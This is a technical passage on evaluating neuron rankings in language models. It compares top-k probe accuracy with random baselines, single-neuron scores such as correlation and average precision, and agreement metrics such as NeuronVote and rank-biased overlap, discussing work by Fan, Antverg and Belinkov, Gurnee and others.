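The lead also shrinks because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With 30 neurons, Ridge's probe is wrong on 5% of words and the probe trained on randomly chosen neurons is wrong on 19%. With 100 neurons, the error rates are 2% and 8%, so Ridge makes about a quarter as many errors in both cases. The ranking still matters at 100 neurons, but the remaining differences are small enough for rounding and noise to hide them.

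One conclusion Fan and colleagues draw from the table is that the metric gives an advantage to rankings produced by similar methods, since Ridge and Lasso come from linear probes and the metric also uses a linear probe. The table supports this only weakly. Lasso leads PROBELESS by a single point at 30 and 50 neurons and ties with it at 70 and 100. Ridge has a clearer lead, but its neurons may encode parts of speech better. Separating the two explanations would require evaluating the rankings with a probe from another family, as Antverg and Belinkov do.

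Fan and colleagues also conclude that the probe can memorize, because it does well even with random neurons. But random neurons would also do well if information about parts of speech were spread across much of the layer. Running a control task with random labels on the same sets of neurons would help distinguish these explanations. Memorization would be more likely if accuracy on the random labels rose as steeply with $k$ as accuracy on the real ones. Instead of using a probe to judge the rankings, they turned to a metric based on how much ranking methods agree with each other.

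### Very small sets

The top $k$ neurons outperform random neurons by the widest margin when $k$ is very small. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on one to eight MLP neurons in seven Pythia open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 attributes, including a file's programming language and a person's occupation. For each attribute, they selected $k$ neurons by one of several rules and trained a new logistic regression on them.

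The table gives results for three rules and for random neurons. The exact search looks for the best possible set of $k$ neurons for a linear classifier. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the probe finds). Scores are averages over models and attributes, using the best layer for each.

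| Selection rule | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

With one neuron, the difference of means scores 0.26 higher than random choice, while the three rules differ by at most 0.014. The score therefore separates the rules clearly from random choice but barely from each other. As in multilingual BERT, probe weights do slightly worse than a competing method with the smallest neuron sets and catch up as the sets grow.

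Exact search partly makes up for the lack of a known best ranking. For small $k$, an algorithm can prove that no other set of $k$ neurons gives a lower training loss. Gurnee and colleagues made this feasible by searching only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means. Even so, the search often hit its one-minute limit, and at eight neurons it scored below the much simpler L1 weights. A proof of optimality also applies only to one loss function, one penalty and the training data, so it does not guarantee the best score on new data.

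Precision and recall can also show how a neuron differs from the attribute. Perfect recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the attribute. For example, one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions.

High scores can be misleading if the test data contain too few difficult cases. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, although more than half of the text that activated it was section headings. Section headings are so rare in a random sample of text that they hardly affected the score.

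### Selecting with L1 and refitting with L2

Gurnee and colleagues' approach of selecting neurons with one probe and testing them with another has a common version that uses two different penalties. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, describe it in full:

1. Train a linear probe with an L1 penalty on all neurons.
2. Adjust the strength of the penalty until about $k$ weights differ from zero. These $k$ neurons are the selected set.
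3. Discard the weights and train a new probe on the selected neurons with an L2 penalty, choosing its strength on separate data.
4. Train the same kind of L2 probe on random sets of equal size and compare.

The L1 penalty selects the neurons, but a penalty strong enough to remove thousands of them also shrinks the remaining weights, so the L1 probe may predict less accurately than another probe could with the same neurons. The new probe uses a different penalty and avoids this problem.

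The protocol produces a separate set of neurons for each $k$ rather than a ranking. Weakening the penalty can add a new neuron and remove an old one, so the set of 50 may not contain the set of 10. To get a ranking, researchers can sort neurons by their weights in a single L1 probe, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Using linear probes for both selection and evaluation also leaves the problem of resemblance unsolved, because both probes are linear whatever the penalty.

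Wang and colleagues used the protocol to measure how widely language models spread information about whether a sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For each of six open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to tell the two versions apart. They treated each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, pooled the neurons from all layers, and selected sets containing between 0.01% and 0.5% of them.

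Even the smallest sets, with about ten neurons, worked well. But random sets of the same sizes, averaged over 30 draws, also did clearly better than chance. The selected neurons outperformed the random ones most when the sets were smallest, as in the older models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models spread information about grammaticality widely, while a few neurons hold an unusually large share of it.

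Memorization is a less likely explanation here than in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, and the errors differ from the random insertions and deletions in the training data, so memorizing words alone would help a probe little.

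Another reason random sets do well is that the neurons here are coordinates of a layer's output. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these coordinates have no special standing, so there is little reason to expect a model to store an attribute in one coordinate rather than in a mixture of many. If the attribute is encoded along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates, almost any coordinate will carry some of the signal.

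Random sets are not always a fair comparison. The neurons Wang and colleagues selected came from many layers but were concentrated in the last one, whereas a purely random set contains about the same number from each layer. Some of the selected neurons' lead could therefore come from choosing a good layer rather than good neurons within it.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) removes this ambiguity. It ranks feed-forward neurons by how well they indicate that a model's answer is false, then compares each top-$k$ set with 250 random sets that contain the same number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for all three models at every set size from 4 to 256. In another comparison, they had an advantage only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and, by a small margin, up to 128 for Llama, and had none at any size for Qwen. A few hundred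 random neurons recovered much of the signal.

The Qwen result is a reason to report the random baseline for every model and dataset, since the selected neurons' accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The number of random sets also matters because, if none of $n$ random sets matches the selected set's accuracy, the probability of getting this result by chance is at most $1/(n+1)$, which is about 3% with 30 sets and 0.4% with 250.

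### What the controls can repair

High top-$k$ accuracy on new data, well above that of random sets, is good evidence that the set encodes the attribute. Each control guards against a different error. Evaluating with a probe from another family reduces the advantage of rankings that come from similar probes, but both probes may still memorize. Control tasks detect memorization, but they don't detect when a set does well only because its neurons come from a good layer. Comparison with random sets matched by layer does, but it is less informative at large $k$, where nearly any set does well. Differences are clearer at small $k$, but testing only there understates methods such as LINEAR that do better with larger sets. A sound comparison therefore uses several controls and reports accuracy across the full range of $k$.

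No control can recover the order of neurons within a set, because a probe on ten neurons has the same accuracy for all 3,628,800 orderings. Measuring accuracy at every $k$ helps, because it shows how much each added neuron contributes. But that contribution depends on the neurons already in the set. In the four-neuron example, C is exactly as informative as B but adds nothing once B is in the set.

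The controls also do not test whether the model uses a neuron. Neuron A in that example follows tense perfectly and passes all of them, even though it has no effect on the output. A linear probe and one from another family both reach 100% accuracy with A alone, while a neuron chosen at random gives 82.5% on average. A control task would not reveal this lack of effect either. A has the same value for every past-tense verb, so a probe on A could predict random labels for a large vocabulary of verbs only about half the time, and the probe's selectivity would be close to 50 points.

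## Matching single neurons to labels without a probe

Top-$k$ probe accuracy depends partly on the probe. Other scores avoid this by comparing each neuron's activations directly with the labels. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) treated each neuron as a classifier. They scored 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large on each of 1,641 concepts, using sentences with and without the concept. Sorting neurons by such a score gives a ranking, and the score can also be used to evaluate rankings from other methods.

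### Five scores

Let $h_w$ be a neuron's activation on word $w$, and let $y_w$ be 1 if the word has the label and 0 if not. The mean difference is $\Delta = \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_0$, the average activation on words with the label minus the average on all other words.

The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_w (h_w-\bar{h})(y_w-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_w (h_w-\bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w (y_w-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma},$$

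where $p$ is the share of words that have the label and $\sigma$ is the neuron's standard deviation. Since $p$ is the same for every neuron, ranking by correlation means ranking by mean difference in units of standard deviation. Gurnee and colleagues also list the F-statistic, which divides the variance between the two groups of words by the variance within them. With two groups it always rises with $r^2$, so it gives the same ranking as the absolute correlation.

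IoU and F1 require a threshold above which a neuron counts as active. Let TP be the number of words with the label on which the neuron is active, FP the number of other words on which it is active, and FN the number of words with the label on which it is inactive. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}.$$

F1 rises whenever IoU does, so the two always produce the same ranking. The neuron in the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.19, has an F1 of 0.32.

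Average precision, the score Suau and colleagues use, needs no threshold. It sorts the words from highest to lowest activation and computes

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the share of the first $n$ words that have the label, and $R_n$ is the share of all words with the label that are among those $n$. If the four highest activations belong to a past, a past, a present and a past verb, and there are no other past verbs, the score is $(1 + 1 + 3/4)/3$, or 0.92. A neuron with random activations scores about $p$, so 0.6 is impressive for a label on 1% of words and poor for a label on half of them.

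### Removing labels and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores of this kind to find which ones can be used to judge whether a short description, such as "pet", fits a neuron. Its opening example has images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so "pet" is the correct description.

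| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share is also perfect for "animal", which is too general, and the second for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU singles out "pet". Probing research usually calls the first share precision and the second recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap these names because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

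They turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too general. A good score should fall in both cases. The table shows the percentage of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over eight sets of neurons from image and language models. For a score to pass, this percentage had to exceed 90% in both tests, both for these neurons and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

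| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC, label predicts activity | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Average precision, activation predicts label | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| Share of active inputs with the label (their "recall") | 99% | 0% | fail |
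| AUC, label predicts activity | 95% | 59% | fail |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | fail |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Either metric can measure how well the activation predicts the label or how well the label predicts the activation. Suau and colleagues' average precision measures the first.

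Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Removing half the labels lowered the mean difference by 0.22 for a simulated neuron active on half of all inputs, but by only 0.0003 for one active on one input in a thousand. Removing labels leaves the neuron active on some unlabelled inputs, but when the concept is rare, there are so many other unlabelled inputs that the average activation over all of them hardly changes.

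Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random changes with real narrower and broader categories, and the same scores passed. The choice of inputs also affects the results. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample consisted of the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, a common way to reduce the amount of labelling.

Scores that fail because they barely change when labels are missing can still be convenient for researchers who compare generated images of a concept with ordinary images. Some of the ordinary images will also show the concept without having the label. Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on such a score alone. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which uses generated images, reports mean activation and AUC together with a correlation on real images.

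### When the attribute is fixed and the neuron varies

These tests compare concepts for a given neuron, while a ranking compares neurons for a given concept. The mean difference's failure in these tests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that PROBELESS, which ranks neurons by the size of their mean differences, produces bad rankings.

One part of the failure does carry over. The mean difference can give almost full marks to a neuron that responds to far more than the label, and this depends only on the neuron and the label, not on which of them the researcher varies. Suppose one neuron is 1 on exactly the words with the label and 0 elsewhere, so its mean difference is 1. A broader neuron is also 1 on an equal number of other words. Its mean difference is

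$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0 when half of all words have the label, 0.89 when a tenth do, and 0.999 when one in a thousand does. For the rarest label, the two neurons nearly tie, and the broader one ranks higher if its activations are 1% larger. Correlation still separates them, at 1 for the narrower neuron and 0.71 for the broader one, because the broader neuron has a larger standard deviation.

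The problem is small for an attribute such as tense, because Antverg and Belinkov average only over words that have the attribute, and with two labels neither is likely to be very rare. Fan and colleagues' variant is more susceptible to it because its comparison includes all other words.

With more than two labels, PROBELESS also ranks neurons higher if they split the labels evenly. Five labels, for example, form ten pairs. If a neuron's average activation is 1 on one label and 0 on the rest, its averages differ in four of those pairs. If the average is 1 on two labels and 0 on the other three, they differ in six. The second neuron therefore ranks higher even though it matches no single label. This may suit someone looking for neurons that matter for the attribute as a whole, but not for one specific label such as past tense.

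A metric that passes both tests can still rank neurons badly. Cosine similarity passes both, but it depends on a neuron's average activation. In the four-neuron example, the constant neuron D has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the past-tense label, the same as the perfect neuron A and higher than B's 0.57. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they added 1 to every activation in an image model. Cosine similarity then almost completely failed to match neurons with their concepts, while the other scores were unaffected.

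They also ran an experiment that is closer to ranking neurons. They took neurons whose concept is known, mostly from output layers, scored every neuron-concept pair, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. Matching a concept to the wrong neuron counts as an error here. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, 0.70 for mean difference and 0.69 for average precision.

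Mean difference and average precision did especially badly in one test with nested concepts. On 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier, mean difference, average precision and correlation all scored above 0.99. After Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 neurons for broader categories, mean difference fell to 0.19 and average precision to 0.11, while correlation fell only to 0.94. Average precision uses only the order of the activations, so a neuron for one dog breed may look like a dog neuron if it gives other dogs slightly higher values than everything else. Output neurons may differ from hidden ones, but the result is a reason to prefer correlation when an attribute has both broad and narrow labels. Average precision also did worse than correlation on two sets of units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing colour, scoring 0.40 and 0.13 against 0.89 and 0.47.

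### Choosing the best of many neurons

A ranking picks the highest scores out of thousands, and some of them are high by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large this effect can be. If a score is the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of $N$ measured scores is further from its true value than

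$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent inputs. Yan and colleagues derived this for one neuron and many candidate concepts, but the argument also works for one concept and many neurons. With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.04 for a single neuron and 0.09 for 414,720 neurons.

For AUC, the corresponding margin for a label on one input in a thousand is about 32 times as wide. The simple share of agreement converged fastest in the simulations, but it is a poor score because it failed both label tests, and a neuron that is never active agrees with such a rare label 99.9% of the time.

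Small datasets make the problem much worse. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used average precision to rank neurons for the "Big Five" personality traits on the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire. If 12 of 60 statements have a label, the best of 400,000 independent neurons with no information about it would reach an AUC of about 0.9 by chance. With 1,000 sentences that have the label and 1,000 that don't, the best would reach only about 0.56. Correlations between neurons in a real model reduce this effect but do not remove it.

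Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how much neurons' scores are inflated when they are computed on the same data used to select the neurons. They audited 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and scored single MLP neurons by $d'$, conventionally the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. In one representative model, the selected neurons had a $d'$ of about 6 on the selection data and about 2 on new data. Several concepts scored below the level that meaningless pseudo-concepts reached.

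A $d'$ of 2 is still a clear signal. If the activations are normally distributed with equal spread, an input with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than one without it about 92% of the time. But a $d'$ of 6 would mean almost no overlap, so the original score greatly overstated how well these neurons separate the two groups. Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis or, as *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes, "double dipping". Ranking the neurons on one part of the data and reporting their scores on another avoids it.

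### The score decides which neurons turn up

If a score measures the wrong pattern, computing it on new data does not fix the problem. Neuroscientists have found neurons in animals that respond most to one number and less to smaller and larger ones, so their response curve is bell-shaped. To look for similar neurons in language models, Wu and colleagues recorded MLP neurons on the prompt "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 40.

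In every model, the top neurons ranked by correlation with the number all had activations that rose or fell steadily as the number increased. None was bell-shaped, which was inevitable because a neuron whose activation peaks halfway and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of zero.

Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activations on held-out numbers. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of its variance than a straight line did and had its turning point between 5 and 36. Up to 43% of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped. The share was high in most Llama, Phi and Mistral models and low or zero in Qwen models, although every model had some bell-shaped neurons further down the ranking.

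The exact percentages depend on these cut-offs, but the zero under linear ranking does not. Quadratic ranking also misses some informative neurons. For example, a neuron that is active only on even numbers would rank near the bottom under both criteria, even though it carries exact information about the number.

### Information that neurons carry jointly

All of these scores rate one neuron at a time, and they measure whether a neuron encodes a concept, not whether the model uses it. Wu and colleagues found that setting the most selective single neurons to a fixed value damaged the output without producing the concept, whereas shifting many neurons together did produce it.

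The scores also miss information that only a combination of neurons carries. Suppose the label $z$ is +1 or −1, one neuron equals $z + e$, and another equals $e$, where $e$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The first neuron's correlation with the label is only 0.32, and the second's is zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives $z$ exactly, so a linear probe on the pair reaches 100% accuracy. Any ranking by single-neuron scores would place the second neuron among the useless ones.

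In a more extreme case, two independent neurons each take the values +1 and −1 with equal chance, and the label is their product. The two neurons together determine the label, but neither gives any information about it alone, and a linear probe on both also fails. Low scores for every neuron in a layer are therefore weak evidence that the layer does not encode an attribute.

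## Agreement between methods and between repeated runs

All the scores so far compare neurons with labels, but researchers can also compare rankings with each other. If several methods select the same neurons, or one method selects them again from new data, the selection is less likely to be an accident. These comparisons don't need a probe or a known correct ranking, but the conclusions they support depend on why the rankings agree.

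### Overlap and its chance level

The simplest measure of agreement is the number of neurons that two top-$k$ sets share. Two sets of $k$ neurons chosen at random from $d$ share $k^2/d$ neurons on average, because each neuron in the first set has a probability of $k/d$ of also being in the second. For 100 of 768 neurons this average is about 13, and only about one pair of random sets in a hundred shares more than 20. Three random sets of 100 have an average of about $k^3/d^2 = 1.7$ neurons in common.

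Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons of LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS in multilingual BERT. In all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, all three sets shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. This is a modest result, since two shared neurons are enough. In most combinations, LINEAR and PROBELESS overlapped more than any other pair. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable because both methods are meant to find neurons that separate the labels well, LINEAR with a classifier and PROBELESS with averages.

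The intersection over union (IoU), which an earlier section applied to words, is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is lower than the share of neurons the sets have in common. For example, two sets of 100 that share 50 have half their neurons in common, but their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the sets. With 768 neurons in total, it is about 0.007 for sets of 10, 0.020 for sets of 30 and 0.034 for sets of 50, so an IoU of 0.05 is well above chance for sets of 10 but close to it for sets of 50.

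### Comparing ordered lists

Overlap ignores order, so two top-ten lists that contain the same neurons in opposite order have an IoU of 1. The standard way to compare orders is Kendall's tau, which is based on the number of pairs of items that the two lists put in opposite order. It requires both lists to contain the same items, but two top-$k$ lists usually contain different ones.

Fan and colleagues compare only the top neurons because noise would dominate a comparison of full rankings. Researchers could apply Kendall's tau to full rankings, since they contain the same 768 neurons, but in about 87% of the 294,528 neuron pairs, both neurons fall outside a given top-50 set. Most of these neurons have little to do with the attribute, so their order is largely noise.

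In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) adapted Kendall's tau to such lists. They add up a penalty for every pair of items that appear in at least one list:

- If both items are in both lists, the penalty is 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both items and the other only one, the second list implicitly ranks the item it contains higher. The penalty is 1 if the first list has the opposite order.
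- If each item is in a different list, the lists must disagree about their order, and the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both items and the other neither, nobody can tell whether the orders differ. The penalty is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and 1/2 is the neutral choice.

For example, suppose one method ranks neurons 1, 2 and 3 at the top, in that order, and another ranks 1, 4 and 5. These five neurons form ten pairs. The four pairs that include neuron 1 get no penalty, because both lists put it first. The four pairs that combine 2 or 3 with 4 or 5 get a penalty of 1 each. The pairs 2–3 and 4–5 get a penalty of 1/2 each, for a total of 5.

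This distance treats a swap of the first two neurons like a swap of the last two. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced a measure that gives more weight to the top, rank-biased overlap, in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. It first computes the agreement at each depth $d$, which is the share of common items among the first $d$ of each list $S$ and $L$, and then takes a weighted average:

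$$A_d = \frac{\lvert S_{1:d}\cap L_{1:d}\rvert}{d}, \qquad \text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}A_d.$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall. With $p=0.9$, the first ten positions account for about 86% of the score. With $p=0.98$, the first 50 account for about 85%, so this value is better suited to comparing top-50 sets.

The score works for lists that share only some items. If the lists are cut off at some depth, the score has a lower and an upper bound, which move closer together as more positions become known. With $p=0.9$, two identical top-ten lists have a score between 0.86 and 1, whatever comes after the tenth position. If one of the lists is reversed, the score is between 0.37 and 0.51, although the overlap between the two lists is the same in both cases.

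Tied neurons can distort both overlap and rank-biased overlap. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) show that sorting tied items by their identifier inflates the similarity, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Probes with an L1 penalty are prone to this problem because they give many neurons a weight of exactly zero. If two such probes each have only 20 nonzero weights, software that breaks ties by neuron number fills the other 30 places in each top-50 set with low-numbered neurons, and the two sets will share many of them. One remedy is to average the agreement over all possible orders of the tied items. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that does this.

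### AvgOverlap and NeuronVote

Fan and colleagues score each method by how well its top neurons match those of other methods. They assume that neurons found by several methods carry more information about the attribute than neurons found by only one.

Their first metric, AvgOverlap, is a method's average IoU with the others. If $o(m_i,m_j)$ is the IoU of the top-$s$ sets of methods $m_i$ and $m_j$, and there are $M$ methods, then

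$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m_i) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i} o(m_i,m_j).$$

Their second metric, NeuronVote, takes order into account. It borrows from the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks the candidates and higher places earn more points. Each method $m$ gives its first neuron $s$ points, its second $s-1$, and so on down to 1 point. Neurons outside its top-$s$ set get none. With positions counted from 0, neuron $n$ receives

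$$V(n) = \sum_{m\,:\,n\in S_m}\bigl(s-\text{index}(S_m,n)\bigr),$$

where $S_m$ is the top-$s$ list of method $m$. The $s$ neurons with the most points form the consensus set $S_{best}$, and a method's NeuronVote is the IoU of its own top-$s$ set with $S_{best}$.

In a small example with $s=3$, method X ranks neurons 1, 2 and 3 at the top, method Y ranks 2, 1 and 4, and method Z ranks 5, 1 and 6.

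| Neuron | Points from X | Points from Y | Points from Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The consensus set is neurons 1, 2 and 5. Each method has two of these in its own set, so all three methods get a NeuronVote of 2/4, or 0.5. But neuron 5 is in the consensus only because Z ranked it first. Without Z's points, the consensus is 1, 2 and either 3 or 4. Z shares only one neuron with that set, so its score falls to 1/5, or 0.2, while X and Y each still score 0.5 when their own points are left out. Z also scores lower on AvgOverlap, with 0.2 compared with 0.35 for X and Y.

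When a method votes in the consensus it is scored against, its own vote can hide its disagreement with the other methods. Fan and colleagues' formula for the consensus sums over all methods, which would include the one under evaluation, but they describe a procedure that leaves it out, and their scores fit that procedure. A random ranking that voted for itself would put some of its own neurons into the consensus and score above chance. Their random ranking has a NeuronVote of 0.021, close to the 0.020 expected for two unrelated sets, averaged over the set sizes they used.

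They applied both metrics to six methods on BERT, with parts of speech as the attribute. The table gives the averages over three layers (1, 6 and 12) and three set sizes (10, 30 and 50). In the table, IoU refers to the ranking method, not the overlap between sets.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net (L1 and L2) | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso (L1 only) | 0.240 | 0.473 |
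| Ridge (L2 only) | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| GAUSSIAN | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The two metrics produce almost the same order. PROBELESS also had the highest NeuronVote in all three layers of both RoBERTa and XLM-R. On BERT's first layer, the elastic net scored slightly higher, at 0.501 against 0.497.

Fan and colleagues report in their abstract that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only the best-matching pairs reach that figure. PROBELESS and the elastic net overlapped by 66%, and the elastic net and Lasso by up to 64%. PROBELESS and Lasso reached 55%, Ridge at most 29% with any method, and PROBELESS and IoU at most 30%. The six AvgOverlap scores in the table average only 0.20, which for two sets of 50 means about 17 shared neurons. The paper uses the same symbol for IoU values and plain shares, so it is unclear which the percentages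 are. For two sets of 50, 66% would mean about 40 shared neurons as an IoU value and 33 as a plain share.

### When shared neurons are better neurons

The assumption behind both metrics holds if the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose 50 of 768 neurons are relevant to an attribute, and each of two methods returns a top-50 set in which half the neurons are relevant. If their mistakes are independent, the sets share an average of 12.5 relevant neurons and 0.9 irrelevant ones. A shared neuron then has about a 93% chance of being relevant, compared with 50% for a neuron from one set.

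Suppose a ranking method selects 50 neurons, each with a 50% probability of being relevant. If a second method is a copy of the first, the two sets share all 50 neurons, but this agreement doesn't make any of them more likely to be relevant. A high agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how independent the methods are.

Fan and colleagues argue that their metrics do not favour similar methods. PROBELESS uses averages and the next two methods use probes, yet all three select similar neurons. PROBELESS and IoU both work directly with activations, but their scores are very different. PROBELESS overlaps slightly more with the elastic net than Lasso does (0.524 against 0.516), although Lasso differs from the elastic net by only one penalty term.

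But PROBELESS and an L1 probe are more closely related than they seem. Before training, all the probe's weights are zero, and it gives every word a probability of 1/2 of belonging to the concept. Fan and colleagues train their probes on equal numbers of words with and without the concept. For $N$ words, the slope of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ (without the penalty) with respect to the weight of neuron $i$ is then

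$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i} = -\sum_w\left(y_w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)h_{w,i} = -\frac{N}{4}\,\Delta_i,$$

where $y_w$ is 1 for words of the concept and 0 for the others, and $\Delta_i$ is the neuron's mean difference. An L1 penalty keeps a weight at zero unless the slope is steeper than $\lambda_1$. If we start with a very strong penalty and slowly relax it, the first neuron to receive any weight is the one with the largest mean difference. Apart from the sign, that is also PROBELESS's first choice. The two methods diverge later, because the probe takes into account what the neurons it already uses contribute. Still, part of their agreement follows from the arithmetic and would occur whether or not the mean difference is a good measure of importance.

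Agreement can also come from an obvious property of the model that has little to do with the attribute. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares methods that each select 30% of a model's units to mask. At that size, two random selections have an IoU of about 0.18. Three simple methods, based on the size of weights or activations, had an average IoU of about 0.72 on the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.44 on its MLP layers. On Qwen3 8B, they averaged 0.49 on attention layers and 0.37 on MLP layers. The paper attributes the high value to the size of Llama's attention weights, which led all three methods to select similar units. Methods that trace the output back to individual units agreed more evenly, at 0.63 to 0.68 on both models and both kinds of layer. Their agreement therefore doesn't depend on the size of the attention weights, but these methods also resemble each other,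 which could make them agree.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote the others. Their results contain a mild case of this. They compared PROBELESS with the elastic net under 15 groups of voters, and PROBELESS won 12 times. The elastic net's three wins all came from groups that included Lasso. They call the scores in these three cases comparable, but with Lasso as the only voter the elastic net led by 0.516 to 0.449, a larger gap than the two methods had in the overall results.

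Conversely, a new method scores well if it resembles an existing one. To show how researchers could evaluate a new method, Fan and colleagues introduced MeanSelect, which divides PROBELESS's mean difference by the range of the neuron's activations on the concept's words. Its NeuronVote scores on BERT were between 0.402 and 0.476 in the three layers, and they treat these high scores as a reason for confidence in the method. MeanSelect overlapped most with PROBELESS, as they expected from its formula. Adding MeanSelect to the voting methods would probably raise PROBELESS's score as well, without providing any new evidence about the neurons PROBELESS selects.

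Fan and colleagues address these problems by including many different methods and publishing heatmaps of the overlap between every pair. A heatmap can show that a group of methods agree with each other, but not whether they are right. Fan and colleagues also think a method that finds entirely different neurons from the rest is more a theoretical possibility than a practical concern. GAUSSIAN comes close, however, since it overlapped little with any other method.

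GAUSSIAN's last place does not prove that its neurons are bad. With ten neurons, even a linear probe was more accurate using GAUSSIAN's ranking than using LINEAR's. Fan and colleagues connect the low score with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that GAUSSIAN memorizes. But Antverg and Belinkov attribute the memorization to the classifier, not its ranking, so memorization alone cannot explain why the selected neurons differ.

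Redundancy is another possible explanation, because a greedy search skips near copies of neurons it has already chosen, while PROBELESS ranks them together. Suppose a layer contains five useful signals and ten near copies of each. Two greedy searches that each choose one copy per signal at random would share an average of 0.5 neurons out of five, even though their sets are equally informative. PROBELESS includes more of the copies, so it is more likely to share some with other methods, and this redundancy raises its agreement score.

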